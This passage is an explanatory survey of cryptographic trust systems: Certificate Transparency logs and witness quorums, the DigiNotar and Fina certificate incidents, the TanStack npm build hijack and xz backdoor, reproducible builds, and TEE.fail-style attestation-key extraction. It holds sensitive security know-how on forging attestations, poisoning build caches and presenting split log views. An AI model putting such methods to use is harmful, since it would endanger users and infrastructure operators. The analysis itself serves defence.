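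Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector finds the watermark in 95% of a provider's images and raises a false alarm on one real photograph in 100,000. It is then 95,000 times as likely to report a watermark in one of the provider's images as in a real photograph. A newsroom that thought there was a 10% chance that the provider's AI had generated a picture would be more than 99.9% sure after the detector found the watermark.

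That calculation counts only accidental errors. If there is also a 1% chance that someone planted the watermark on a real photograph, the fraction drops to about 95, and the newsroom should be only about 91% sure. A more accurate detector would barely change that percentage, because nearly all the remaining doubt comes from possible forgery.

The risk of forgery also varies from picture to picture. Hardly anyone has a reason to add a watermark to a stranger's holiday photograph, but the subject of an incriminating photograph has an obvious reason to make it look AI-generated. Published false-alarm rates come from tests on ordinary pictures, so they can make a watermark seem more reliable than it is when someone had a motive to forge it. In those cases a court or an editor needs evidence that the possible forger could not have altered, such as the photographer's original file.

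## Public certificate logs, from DigiNotar to the 1.1.1.1 certificates

A public log keeps a copy of each signed record where the signer can't secretly change it, so it can provide evidence that a forger could not have altered. The best-known logs hold the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

When someone visits a bank's website, the bank's server sends the browser a certificate. The browser accepts it if the signature leads back to any certification authority on the browser's trust list. With few exceptions, each authority on that list can sign for any site. An attacker who controls one authority can therefore impersonate sites that have never dealt with it.

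### The intrusion at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certification authority that browsers trusted worldwide. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. An intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held its signing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of July it believed it had contained the intrusion.

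DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites. By the time the certificate's contents appeared publicly on 28 August, someone had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and its users. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They could estimate this because many browsers had sent requests to DigiNotar's server to check whether the certificate was still valid. C2PA made the same kind of request optional to protect privacy.

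The investigators identified 531 false certificates but called the list incomplete, partly because the intruder had tampered with logs that DigiNotar kept on the compromised servers. Because nobody could establish the full number, the safe response was to revoke every certificate the affected authorities had issued and remove those authorities from trust lists. As with Nikon's revocation, this also harmed honest customers.

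A complete list of certificates, kept outside DigiNotar's control, would have helped. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the attack on DigiNotar motivated Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several independent organisations.

### How a certificate gets into a log

*CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes how certificate logging works. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its planned contents to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, and the authority includes the receipts in the finished certificate. The browser does not load the site if the certificate has too few receipts from recognised logs. Many browsers require at least two.

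Log operators don't check whether the site's owner asked for the certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, explains that the logs let people detect false certificates that name them, but don't stop authorities from issuing those certificates. A dishonest authority can log a false certificate, and the site's owner may find it, or leave it out of the logs, and these browsers will reject it.

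### The hash tree

A reader should be able to check that a certificate is in the log without downloading the whole log. They should also be able to check that the operator hasn't removed or changed anything since their last visit. A simple chain of hashes makes the first check slow, because proving that an early entry belongs to the chain means working through every later one. Certificate Transparency instead uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree.

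Suppose a log contains eight certificates. The operator hashes each one to get eight leaves, $h_1$ to $h_8$, then hashes the leaves in pairs, the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234}, h_{5678})$$

The operator signs the root. Changing any certificate would change its leaf and every hash above it, including the root.

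An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. A reader who has the third certificate can compute $h_3$, and the operator supplies three more hashes: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The reader then computes

$$h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234}, h_{5678}).$$

If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log, because nobody can feasibly find a different set of hashes that leads to the same root. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so three hashes are enough for $2^3 = 8$ entries and 30 for $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion. With 32-byte hashes, the larger proof takes up less than a kilobyte.

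A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the reader saved the root $H(h_{1234}, h_{56})$ when the log had six entries. The operator now supplies $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The reader combines the first two hashes and compares the result with the old root, then combines all three and compares that with the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. For a log of a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

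Rekor, a public log of software signatures, uses the same structure.

### When the log operator is hostile

A log operator who deletes a published entry can no longer give a valid consistency proof to anyone who saved the earlier root. If the operator signs a receipt but never adds the certificate, it can't produce an inclusion proof when someone asks for one. A split view, in which the operator shows different versions of the log to different people, is harder to detect.

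Suppose a log operator conspires with a certification authority against one reader, Ana. Version A of the log contains a false certificate for Ana's bank, and version B has a harmless certificate in its place. The operator shows A to Ana and B to the bank, which watches the log for false certificates in its name. Ana's inclusion proof is valid because the certificate is in A, and her consistency proofs are valid as long as the operator only adds to A. The bank's proofs are likewise valid for B.

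Ana cannot detect version B from the operator's data alone. She would have to compare her root with the bank's. The operator must keep showing her version A indefinitely, because no valid consistency proof connects A's old root to a later root of B.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The browsers' two-log rule reduces the risk, because if only one of the two operators is dishonest, the false certificate also has to appear in an honest log. The rule helped when intruders gained access to the signing key of a log run by the certification authority DigiCert. Böck explained in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* that Chrome required receipts from two different logs, so there was always a second receipt from an unaffected log.

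### Witnesses and quorums

Another defence uses witnesses, independent parties who each remember the last root they saw from a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness checks a consistency proof from the old one and countersigns the new root only if the proof is valid. A reader accepts a root only if enough witnesses have countersigned it. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide for software developers, Valsorda notes that a witness needs to store only the latest root of each log, so running one takes few resources.

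An honest witness follows only one version of a log, so to maintain a split view, the operator has to divide the honest witnesses between the two versions and find dishonest ones to sign both.

Suppose there are $n$ witnesses. The reader requires $r$ countersignatures, and a monitor, someone who watches the log for false entries, requires $m$. If the reader accepts A and the monitor accepts B, the two roots together have at least $r + m$ countersignatures from only $n$ witnesses. The number of witnesses who signed both is therefore at least

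$$r + m - n.$$

With three witnesses and two countersignatures required on each side, the operator needs $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ dishonest witness, which can sign A together with the second witness and B together with the third. If the monitor requires countersignatures from all three, the operator needs two dishonest witnesses.

| Witnesses | Reader requires | Monitor requires | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
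|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

If only three of ten witnesses must countersign, the operator can show A to three honest witnesses and B to three other honest ones. Valsorda warns about this case and says that monitors then need countersignatures from at least eight of the ten. The draft internet standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends that monitors check every countersigner that any supported reader trusts. This gives the strongest protection, but a monitor that can't reach one witness may not know whether that witness is offline or has signed a different version.

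The calculation also assumes that the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians are running 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses, but a single Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. The devices' open designs and public log of software updates should make it harder for that team to misuse them secretly, but it would still be a mistake to count them as 15 independent witnesses.

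### Witnessing in 2025 and 2026

In his guide, Valsorda builds a working public directory of encryption keys that requires countersignatures from two of three witnesses. Google's TrustFabric team runs one witness, the VPN company Mullvad runs another, and Valsorda's own organisation, Geomys, runs both the third and the log itself. If monitors also accept any two of the three, Geomys already controls the one witness it would need to present a split view. The directory is a demonstration, and there is no reason to suspect Geomys, but a witness run by the log's operator shouldn't count towards the quorum.

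Few witnesses seem ready for people to rely on. Google is still preparing a production witness and says nobody should rely on its development one for any reason. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness, a staging witness (a near-final trial version), and a production witness that is still under construction. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness "has decent odds of encountering bugs".

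Website certificates may soon make countersigning routine. In Benjamin and colleagues' design, a certification authority first adds an entry to its own log. It then builds the certificate from the entry's details, an inclusion proof and countersignatures. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says this makes it impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree.

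Chrome's rules require signatures from the authority and at least one recognised mirror (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). A mirror checks consistency as a witness does but also keeps a full copy of the log. Since Chrome requires only one mirror, a dishonest authority could send different versions of the log to two honest mirrors. Monitors would notice only if they compared the mirrors, so the advice to check all of them matters here. Google plans to start with a small group of experienced log operators in early 2027, and Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects the new certificates to be in production by the end of that year.

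### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare's service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Someone who impersonated this service could see which sites people look up and send them to false ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certification authority Fina issued 12 certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission.

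Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. The certificates fit that explanation, as they contained names such as test1.hr, and Cloudflare found one issued to a fictional organisation called TEST D.D. Fina had also revoked nine of the 12 before any outsider reported them, five of them within 35 minutes of issue. But Fina had signed the certificates with its real keys, so devices that trusted Fina would have accepted them.

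The first of the 1.1.1.1 certificates dated from 18 February 2024, more than 18 months before anyone reported a problem. On 1 September 2025 a post about a possible unauthorised certificate appeared on the discussion site Hacker News. Cloudflare then received two reports through its vulnerability programme, on 2 and 3 September, and mishandled both. Its staff began to investigate only after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a public Mozilla mailing list on 3 September, described three certificates that were still valid. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening. The next morning Fina revoked the last three, one of which had been usable for 103 days.

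Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept a victim's traffic, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare also acknowledged that it probably could not see an attack that intercepted traffic close to the victim.

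Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the certificates because it operates certificate logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. It listed three failures of its own. Its alert system did not work for certificates issued to IP addresses, it filtered too little to cope with the number of legitimate certificates, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because of the noise.

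Cloudflare called the eventual discovery of the certificates lucky. Unlike browsers, most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require a log receipt, so a dishonest authority could have left the certificates out of the logs and still used them against those programs. Fina's explanation seemed to treat the certificates' appearance in the logs as part of the error. Cloudflare replied that publishing test certificates is not a mistake.

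### Who reads the logs

The Fina certificates were not exposed sooner because nobody who would have recognised them as false had looked. No log operator had hidden them, so better proofs or more witnesses would not have helped. After Zhang's report drew attention to Fina, others searched the public records and by the next day had found more suspect certificates. One was for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others contained private network addresses or malformed names.

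transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the operator's behaviour from the check that the entries themselves are not malicious. It warns that people often forget one of the checks because they assume that a log which has passed some of them is fully verified. A witness can't fill this gap, since it doesn't examine the entries. Valsorda writes that transparency logs are "useless without monitoring".

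Effective monitoring requires someone who knows what should be in the log. An outsider could guess that a certificate for 1.1.1.1 with the name test1.hr was wrong, but only Cloudflare could be sure it hadn't authorised it. A monitor also generally has to download the entire log to find the relevant entries. Small website owners are therefore likely to rely on an alert service, and have to trust it to read the log properly.

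People who read the logs can answer questions that DigiNotar's investigators could not. In October 2026, Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* an attack on the domain systems of three countries and territories, which CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* names as Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. This was laundering, because the attackers took over the systems that genuine authorities used to check who controlled a domain, then obtained certificates from those authorities. An examination of the logs found 32 unauthorised certificates.

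A missing entry can also be informative. In the same month, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) revealed that the certification authority eMudhra had incorrectly generated the private keys for eight of its signing certificates. Since April 2025, anyone could have worked out those keys and used them to impersonate any website. But the logs contained no certificates signed with those keys, so nobody could have used the keys against browsers that require logging. That conclusion holds only if the logs are complete, and it doesn't cover the many other programs that never check for a receipt. Geller (2026) reported in *Weak encryption certificates could have let hackers easily spoof websites* that major browsers blocked the affected certificates.

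Monitors will have less time to find the new certificates in the logs. The certificates will last no more than 47 days, and Chrome's test rules require log operators to keep entries available for only 14 days after expiry. If Fina's certificates had followed that schedule and the operators had kept entries no longer than required, nine of the 12 would have disappeared from the logs by the time of the Hacker News post. Monitors that keep their own copies could still find them, but a website owner who looks only after hearing of a problem might not.

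## The TanStack packages: malicious code with valid build provenance

Software developers usually build programs partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code they download from public registries. The largest registry for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, is npm, which GitHub owns. A package on npm often differs from the source code its maintainers reviewed, because a build service first converts that source into a form ready for use. Anyone who controls the build can add code that isn't in the source.

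Build provenance is a record of the source and build service a package came from. On 11 May 2026 an attacker hijacked the build process of TanStack, a popular collection of tools for making websites, and published malicious packages with valid build provenance.

### How a package gets its provenance

GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) introduced a way to publish packages without a long-lived secret. A project tells npm to accept releases from one named workflow, a series of automated steps that run on a build service such as GitHub's. The provenance record then comes about in four steps:

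1. GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token, a short-lived signed statement that names the project and the workflow.
2. Sigstore, a free public signing service, checks the token. Its certification authority issues a certificate that ties a new signing key to that project and workflow.
3. The workflow uses the key to sign an attestation about the package.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and the time. The certificate expires within minutes, so later readers need that time to confirm that it was still valid at the signing.

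Call the package $P$ and the new key $k$. In simplified form, the attestation is

$$\alpha = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(\mathrm{hash}(P),\ \text{repository},\ \text{workflow},\ \text{build service}\big).$$

Anyone can hash the package they downloaded and compare the result with the attestation. But they can't tell from $\alpha$ whether the code in that repository really produces $P$, so they have to trust the build.

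npm also accepts the identity token as permission to publish. An attacker who gets hold of it can therefore publish a package and obtain a valid signature for it.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an Open Source Security Foundation framework, grades how well a build is protected. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 also requires a hosted build service and signed provenance. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), Level 2 protects well against impostors, because someone who uploads a fake package under a similar name can't produce provenance from the real project's repository. Level 3 adds isolation, which means one build must not be able to tamper with stored files that another build uses, reach the platform's signing secrets, or leave anything behind that influences the next build.

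### Six minutes on 11 May

traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that TanStack's founder, Tanner Linsley, published on the day of the attack. The attacker got outside code into files that the project's automated builds shared, and then used the release build's own identity token to publish. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared on npm, two versions of each package.

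The project's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that the attacker published through TanStack's real release identity without modifying the release workflow. The attacker didn't need a maintainer's npm password or token either. They extracted the trusted publishing credentials while the builds were still running, although GitHub had said in 2025 that such credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused".

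The malicious code was a worm. It stole passwords and keys from machines that installed the packages, then used those credentials to publish infected versions of other packages the victims maintained. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), from the security company StepSecurity, attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and lists the affected packages. They include packages from the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI, and dozens from the automation company UiPath.

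SLSA gives a count of more than 170 affected packages. In *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, NewMaxx (2026) reported at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions on 12 May, and warned that the totals depended on the tracker and were still changing.

Outsiders noticed the attack before TanStack, which had no alerts on its own releases. At about 19:50, a researcher using the name carlini posted a technical analysis listing 14 of the 42 packages and notified npm. Linsley's summary credits the discovery to Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, which says its automated package analyst detected the attack. Either way, the public warning came within about half an hour of the first malicious release.

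That was fast, but the attack still reached other companies. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, from the software company Grafana Labs, reports that the attack hit the company the same day. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to its users.

By about 21:00 TanStack had checked all 295 of its packages and identified the malicious versions, which DigiNotar's investigators never managed to do for its false certificates. Removing the malicious versions took longer because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. For most of the affected versions, TanStack could only attach warnings and ask npm to delete the files. According to Linsley, relying on npm added hours during which people could still install them.

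### Whether the provenance failed

Kurmi wrote that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations" and called the attack the first documented npm worm to produce validly attested malicious packages. SLSA agrees that the attestations were cryptographically valid but says the build never met Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation, and the attack broke all three isolation rules.

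SLSA is right about its own definitions. Kurmi reproduces the attestation, which identifies GitHub's hosted build service but gives no SLSA level, so readers must find out separately which level that service meets. Many people apparently took a valid signature as proof of the highest protection. People could make a similar mistake with the Pixel camera app's security rating.

The reply is less reassuring as a defence of the system, because Level 3 requires certain attacks to be impossible. If one succeeds, the platform by definition wasn't at Level 3. Users benefit from the distinction only if someone tests the isolation before an attacker does. Reaching Level 3 on GitHub also requires developers to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, and to trust whoever controls that workflow.

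Even perfect isolation would not guarantee that the source code is safe. SLSA and Kurmi agree that provenance identifies the pipeline but doesn't show whether it did what its owners intended. The TanStack attestations correctly identified the repository, workflow and build service, but they didn't show that code from outside had entered the build. A user who checked that each package came from the expected builder would have accepted all 84 versions.

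Provenance did what its designers claimed at Level 2, but it gave no protection against this attack. It may have increased the risk for anyone who treated it as a safety check, though there is no evidence of how many people installed a package because its provenance was valid.

The attestations did help in one way, because each contained the address of the workflow run behind it, and both of those runs had failed. The malicious code broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, yet new packages still appeared on npm. Standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. SLSA says that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

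Such an alert could only be sent after the run finished, and the first packages appeared eight seconds before the first run ended. It would also miss an attacker who was careful not to break the tests. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky and thinks malicious code that passed them could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### What GitHub changed

The researcher Adnan Khan had described this kind of attack through shared build files in May 2024, according to the TanStack advisory. On 26 June, more than six weeks after the TanStack attack, GitHub announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that workflows which outsiders can trigger would no longer be able to write to the files that a project's trusted workflows reuse. The change slows some projects down, because the restricted workflows can no longer save files for later runs.

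This closes one path between builds and brings GitHub closer to the isolation that Level 3 describes. It doesn't stop malicious code that arrives some other way, such as through an infected package that the release build installs. GitHub writes in its overview of the changes that no single security capability can stop these attacks.

TanStack published a list of changes the day after the attack. According to SLSA's summary, the project removed the risky type of workflow, pinned every outside tool its workflows use to an exact version, required login methods that resist phishing, and began scanning its workflows automatically. The Open Source Security Foundation does not appear to have responded separately from SLSA.

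### The xz backdoor

In the TanStack attack, the attacker compromised the build of a project with honest maintainers, whereas in the xz case of 2024 the attacker was a maintainer. Most versions of the Linux operating system include xz, a compression tool. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for more than two years, became a maintainer, and released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on affected servers.

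Jia Tan was authorized to publish those versions and signed them with a genuine key, so there was no stolen credential to revoke. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating why logins on a test machine had become slightly slow. By then it had reached mainly test and fast-moving versions of Linux.

Build provenance could have made this attack harder. Jia Tan hid part of the backdoor in the public repository, but the script that activated it was only in the release files. If users had accepted only packages that an automated service built from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the script there too, where other developers might have noticed it. If nobody had noticed, the package would still have had a valid provenance record.

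### Rebuilding packages independently

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, instructions and tools gets exactly the same package, down to the last bit. This removes the need to trust the original build service. If $B(S)$ is the package that a clean build makes from source $S$, a second builder can check whether

$$\mathrm{hash}(P) = \mathrm{hash}\big(B(S)\big).$$

A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would have failed this check because the attacker had added a file of about 2.3 megabytes that wasn't in the source. In the example Kurmi examined, the malicious version unpacked to 3.7 times the size of a clean one. SLSA points out that independent rebuilders work on their own machines, so the contaminated files in TanStack's build system would not have reached them.

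Making a build reproducible takes work because developers have to remove each source of variation. Many builds insert the current time into the package, arrange files in an order that varies between machines, or download the newest version of a tool. Someone also has to investigate every mismatch to find out whether it is an attack or a timestamp the developers forgot to remove, and if mismatches are common, people will learn to ignore them.

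A user can also require several independent builders to agree, accepting a package only if at least $r$ of $n$ builders report the same hash. An attacker then has to control $r$ builders to get a malicious package accepted. But an attacker who controls $n-r+1$ of them can block an honest release by refusing to confirm it. With three builders and two required to agree, either attack requires control of two builders. If all three must agree, a single hostile or broken builder can block every update, including urgent security fixes.

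Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any one builder during a release, and that the chances are independent. The probability of controlling at least two of three is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.03\%.$$

That is a large improvement on 1%. But if there is also a 0.2% chance that the source itself is malicious, the total risk is about 0.23%, and adding builders will hardly reduce it because they would all build the same malicious package. Shared tools have the same effect. If three builders use the same infected compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program), their failures are not independent.

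xz shows how easily this can happen. Linux distributors that built their packages from the official release files would all have reproduced the backdoor and agreed with one another. A comparison between the release files and the public repository would have found a difference. But projects like xz routinely add automatically generated files to their releases, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

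Rebuilding every package is also too much work for most users. They can download packages from a rebuilder they trust, which protects them from the original build service even if the build isn't reproducible. They can also rely on a verifier that checks several kinds of evidence and publishes one signed verdict, which SLSA recommends because few organisations can check every package they depend on. Both solutions give an attacker a new target, although a rebuilder with a small staff and no outside contributors may be easier to defend than thousands of separate projects.

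Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a separate set of requirements, called the Source Track, to address malicious source code. It records who was involved in a change to the code and whether the project's review rules were in force. A user can then refuse packages whose source changes lack a second person's approval. That requirement is hard for small projects to meet, since many have only one active maintainer. Review also fails if the reviewer misses a well-hidden backdoor or if one attacker controls both the author's and the reviewer's accounts.

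### Limiting who can publish

Another defence separates permission to build a package from permission to release it. Linsley noted that under trusted publishing, any code running in the release workflow could obtain a token with permission to publish, and nobody reviewed individual releases. On 22 May, eleven days after the attack, GitHub introduced staged publishing (*Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). The workflow can upload a package only to a waiting area, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it.

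This would probably have stopped the TanStack attack. The maintainers would have found 84 unexpected versions in the waiting area after two failed runs, and would have been very unlikely to approve any. An attacker who tampered with a planned release would have a better chance, because the maintainer would be expecting a new version from the usual workflow. The maintainer would have to examine the finished package, not just the source, to catch the tampering. A project that releases 42 packages together also needs many approvals, and people who approve in bulk tend to stop checking each item.

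Staged publishing was optional at first. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) reported in September that trusted workflows can stage packages by default, and that projects have to opt in to direct publishing. This default is better because projects that have never thought about build attacks are unlikely to look for extra protection. But staging wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who could have approved the release personally.

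npm now also checks packages before people can install them. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the automatic scan typically delays a release by about five minutes, and npm can hold a suspicious package for a person to review. The scan examines the package itself, so valid provenance doesn't help a malicious one pass. It also happens before anyone can install the package, whereas the TanStack packages were available for about half an hour before the first public warning.

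It is uncertain how much malware npm's pre-publication scanning will catch. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but argues that GitHub's existing technology leaves hundreds of malicious packages online each day. Running the same detector earlier would not help with malware it doesn't recognise. Attackers can also rewrite their code until it passes, much as forgers can test their work against a public watermark detector.

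Users can delay updates to allow time for someone to discover malicious code. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, has by default waited three days before proposing new releases, except for security fixes. Three days would have been ample for the TanStack packages, which researchers identified in about half an hour, but far too short for the xz backdoor. The delay has little downside as long as automated scanners and researchers keep examining new releases during the wait.

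## Trusted hardware in the attacker's hands: TEE.fail and related attacks

Someone who relies on a build server, or sends private data to a rented one, usually can't see what software it is running. In remote attestation, the server's processor signs a report on that software. This is meant to let users trust the processor's maker instead of the server's owner, so even the owner should be unable to extract the signing key. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that an owner with less than $1,000 of equipment could extract such a key from an Intel server and sign false reports with it.

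The signing takes place inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates and encrypts part of the computer's memory. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. Intel's SGX protects individual programs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server.

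### How remote attestation works

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe the process for TDX. In simplified form it has five steps:

1. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its code and settings. The result is called the measurement.
2. A remote verifier sends a random number, which the machine includes in its report. This shows that the report is new.
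3. An Intel program in its own protected area signs the measurement and the number with an attestation key.
4. A second protected Intel program signs the attestation key with a provisioning key that belongs to that one machine. Intel issues a certificate for the provisioning key.
5. The verifier follows the signatures back to Intel and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it expected.

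Call the attestation key $a$ and the provisioning key $p$. The verifier receives three linked signatures, of which the last two cover only the public half of a key:

$$q = \mathrm{Sign}_a\big(\text{measurement},\ \text{number}\big), \qquad e = \mathrm{Sign}_p(a), \qquad c = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{Intel}}\big(p,\ \text{chip ID}\big)$$

The chip ID is unique to the processor, but nothing in the three signatures gives its location. Rezabek and colleagues point out that the report therefore shows what code is running but not where. A server in the attacker's garage produces a report as valid as one from a guarded data centre.

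AI models mostly run on graphics processors, and Nvidia's recent ones have their own confidential mode. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), this mode depends on the host processor's protection. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of protected machines, describes the host processor as the trust anchor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the graphics processor signs a report that it is in confidential mode, which a remote verifier checks together with the host's report. The verifier relies on the host's report for evidence about the software that uses the graphics processor, so a genuine Nvidia report can't make up for a false host report.

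### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Each of the three attacks uses an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between a server's processor and its memory. The attacks work because the servers' memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and does not detect when old ciphertext is put back.

| Attack | Memory | Processors | Cost of equipment | What the researchers recovered |
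|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel and AMD servers | Under €50 | Protected data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel Xeon, 5th generation, and AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel provisioning key, and a program's signing keys on AMD |

WireTap and Battering RAM became public on 30 September 2025. The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, obtained a key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a TEE-based blockchain. Intel's verification software accepted the reports the team forged with the key. The team also used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, and received the secret from which the network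 derives its encryption keys.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says that someone with brief access to a server's motherboard, such as a data centre maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The same researchers published an earlier memory attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and chip makers responded with software fixes. Battering RAM still worked after those fixes because the weakness is in the hardware.

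TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the WireTap team's work to DDR5, the newer type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the server's owner already has.

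The provisioning key came from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a server that has all the required security updates. The team used the key to forge a TDX report that passed verification with this status, even though its measurements were nonsensical. Automata's software, which many blockchains use to check Intel's reports, accepted a forged report on a test network.

The researchers also attacked a test copy of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could read its secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. They also attacked dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running software under TDX, by presenting an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, including a chatbot interface, passed Nvidia's attestation while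 running without TEE protection. A user of such a chatbot could have sent it private questions, believing the operator could not read them.

The AMD result was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestations. No criminal use of any of the three attacks seems to have become public, though a victim would have been unlikely to notice an attack.

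### Why one key matters beyond one machine

An attacker who has extracted $p$ can use it to sign their own attestation key, then sign any measurement they like with that key. Intel's certificate $c$ is still genuine. The forged reports don't have to come from the server that held $p$, or from any TEE, so a key stolen from one server is enough to forge reports for any number of unprotected computers. Intel can revoke the certificate only after someone discovers the theft.

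The damage is greater if many machines hold the same secret. All of Secret Network's validators, the computers that run the network, share one master key. TEE.fail read one validator's private key directly from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, without needing a forged report.

Suppose that each of $n$ operators has a probability $x$ of extracting the shared secret, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is

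$$1-(1-x)^n.$$

With 100 operators and a 1% chance for each, this comes to about 63%. Adding operators makes a secret less safe but, as the post from Ritual points out, it makes a result more reliable. If three operators run the same calculation and users compare the answers, all three must cheat for users to accept a false answer. With the same 1% chance for each, that probability is one in a million. Repeating the work can therefore protect a network that uses TEEs only to show that its results are correct, but not one that uses them to keep secrets.

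### What the makers promise

Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to stop these attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update.

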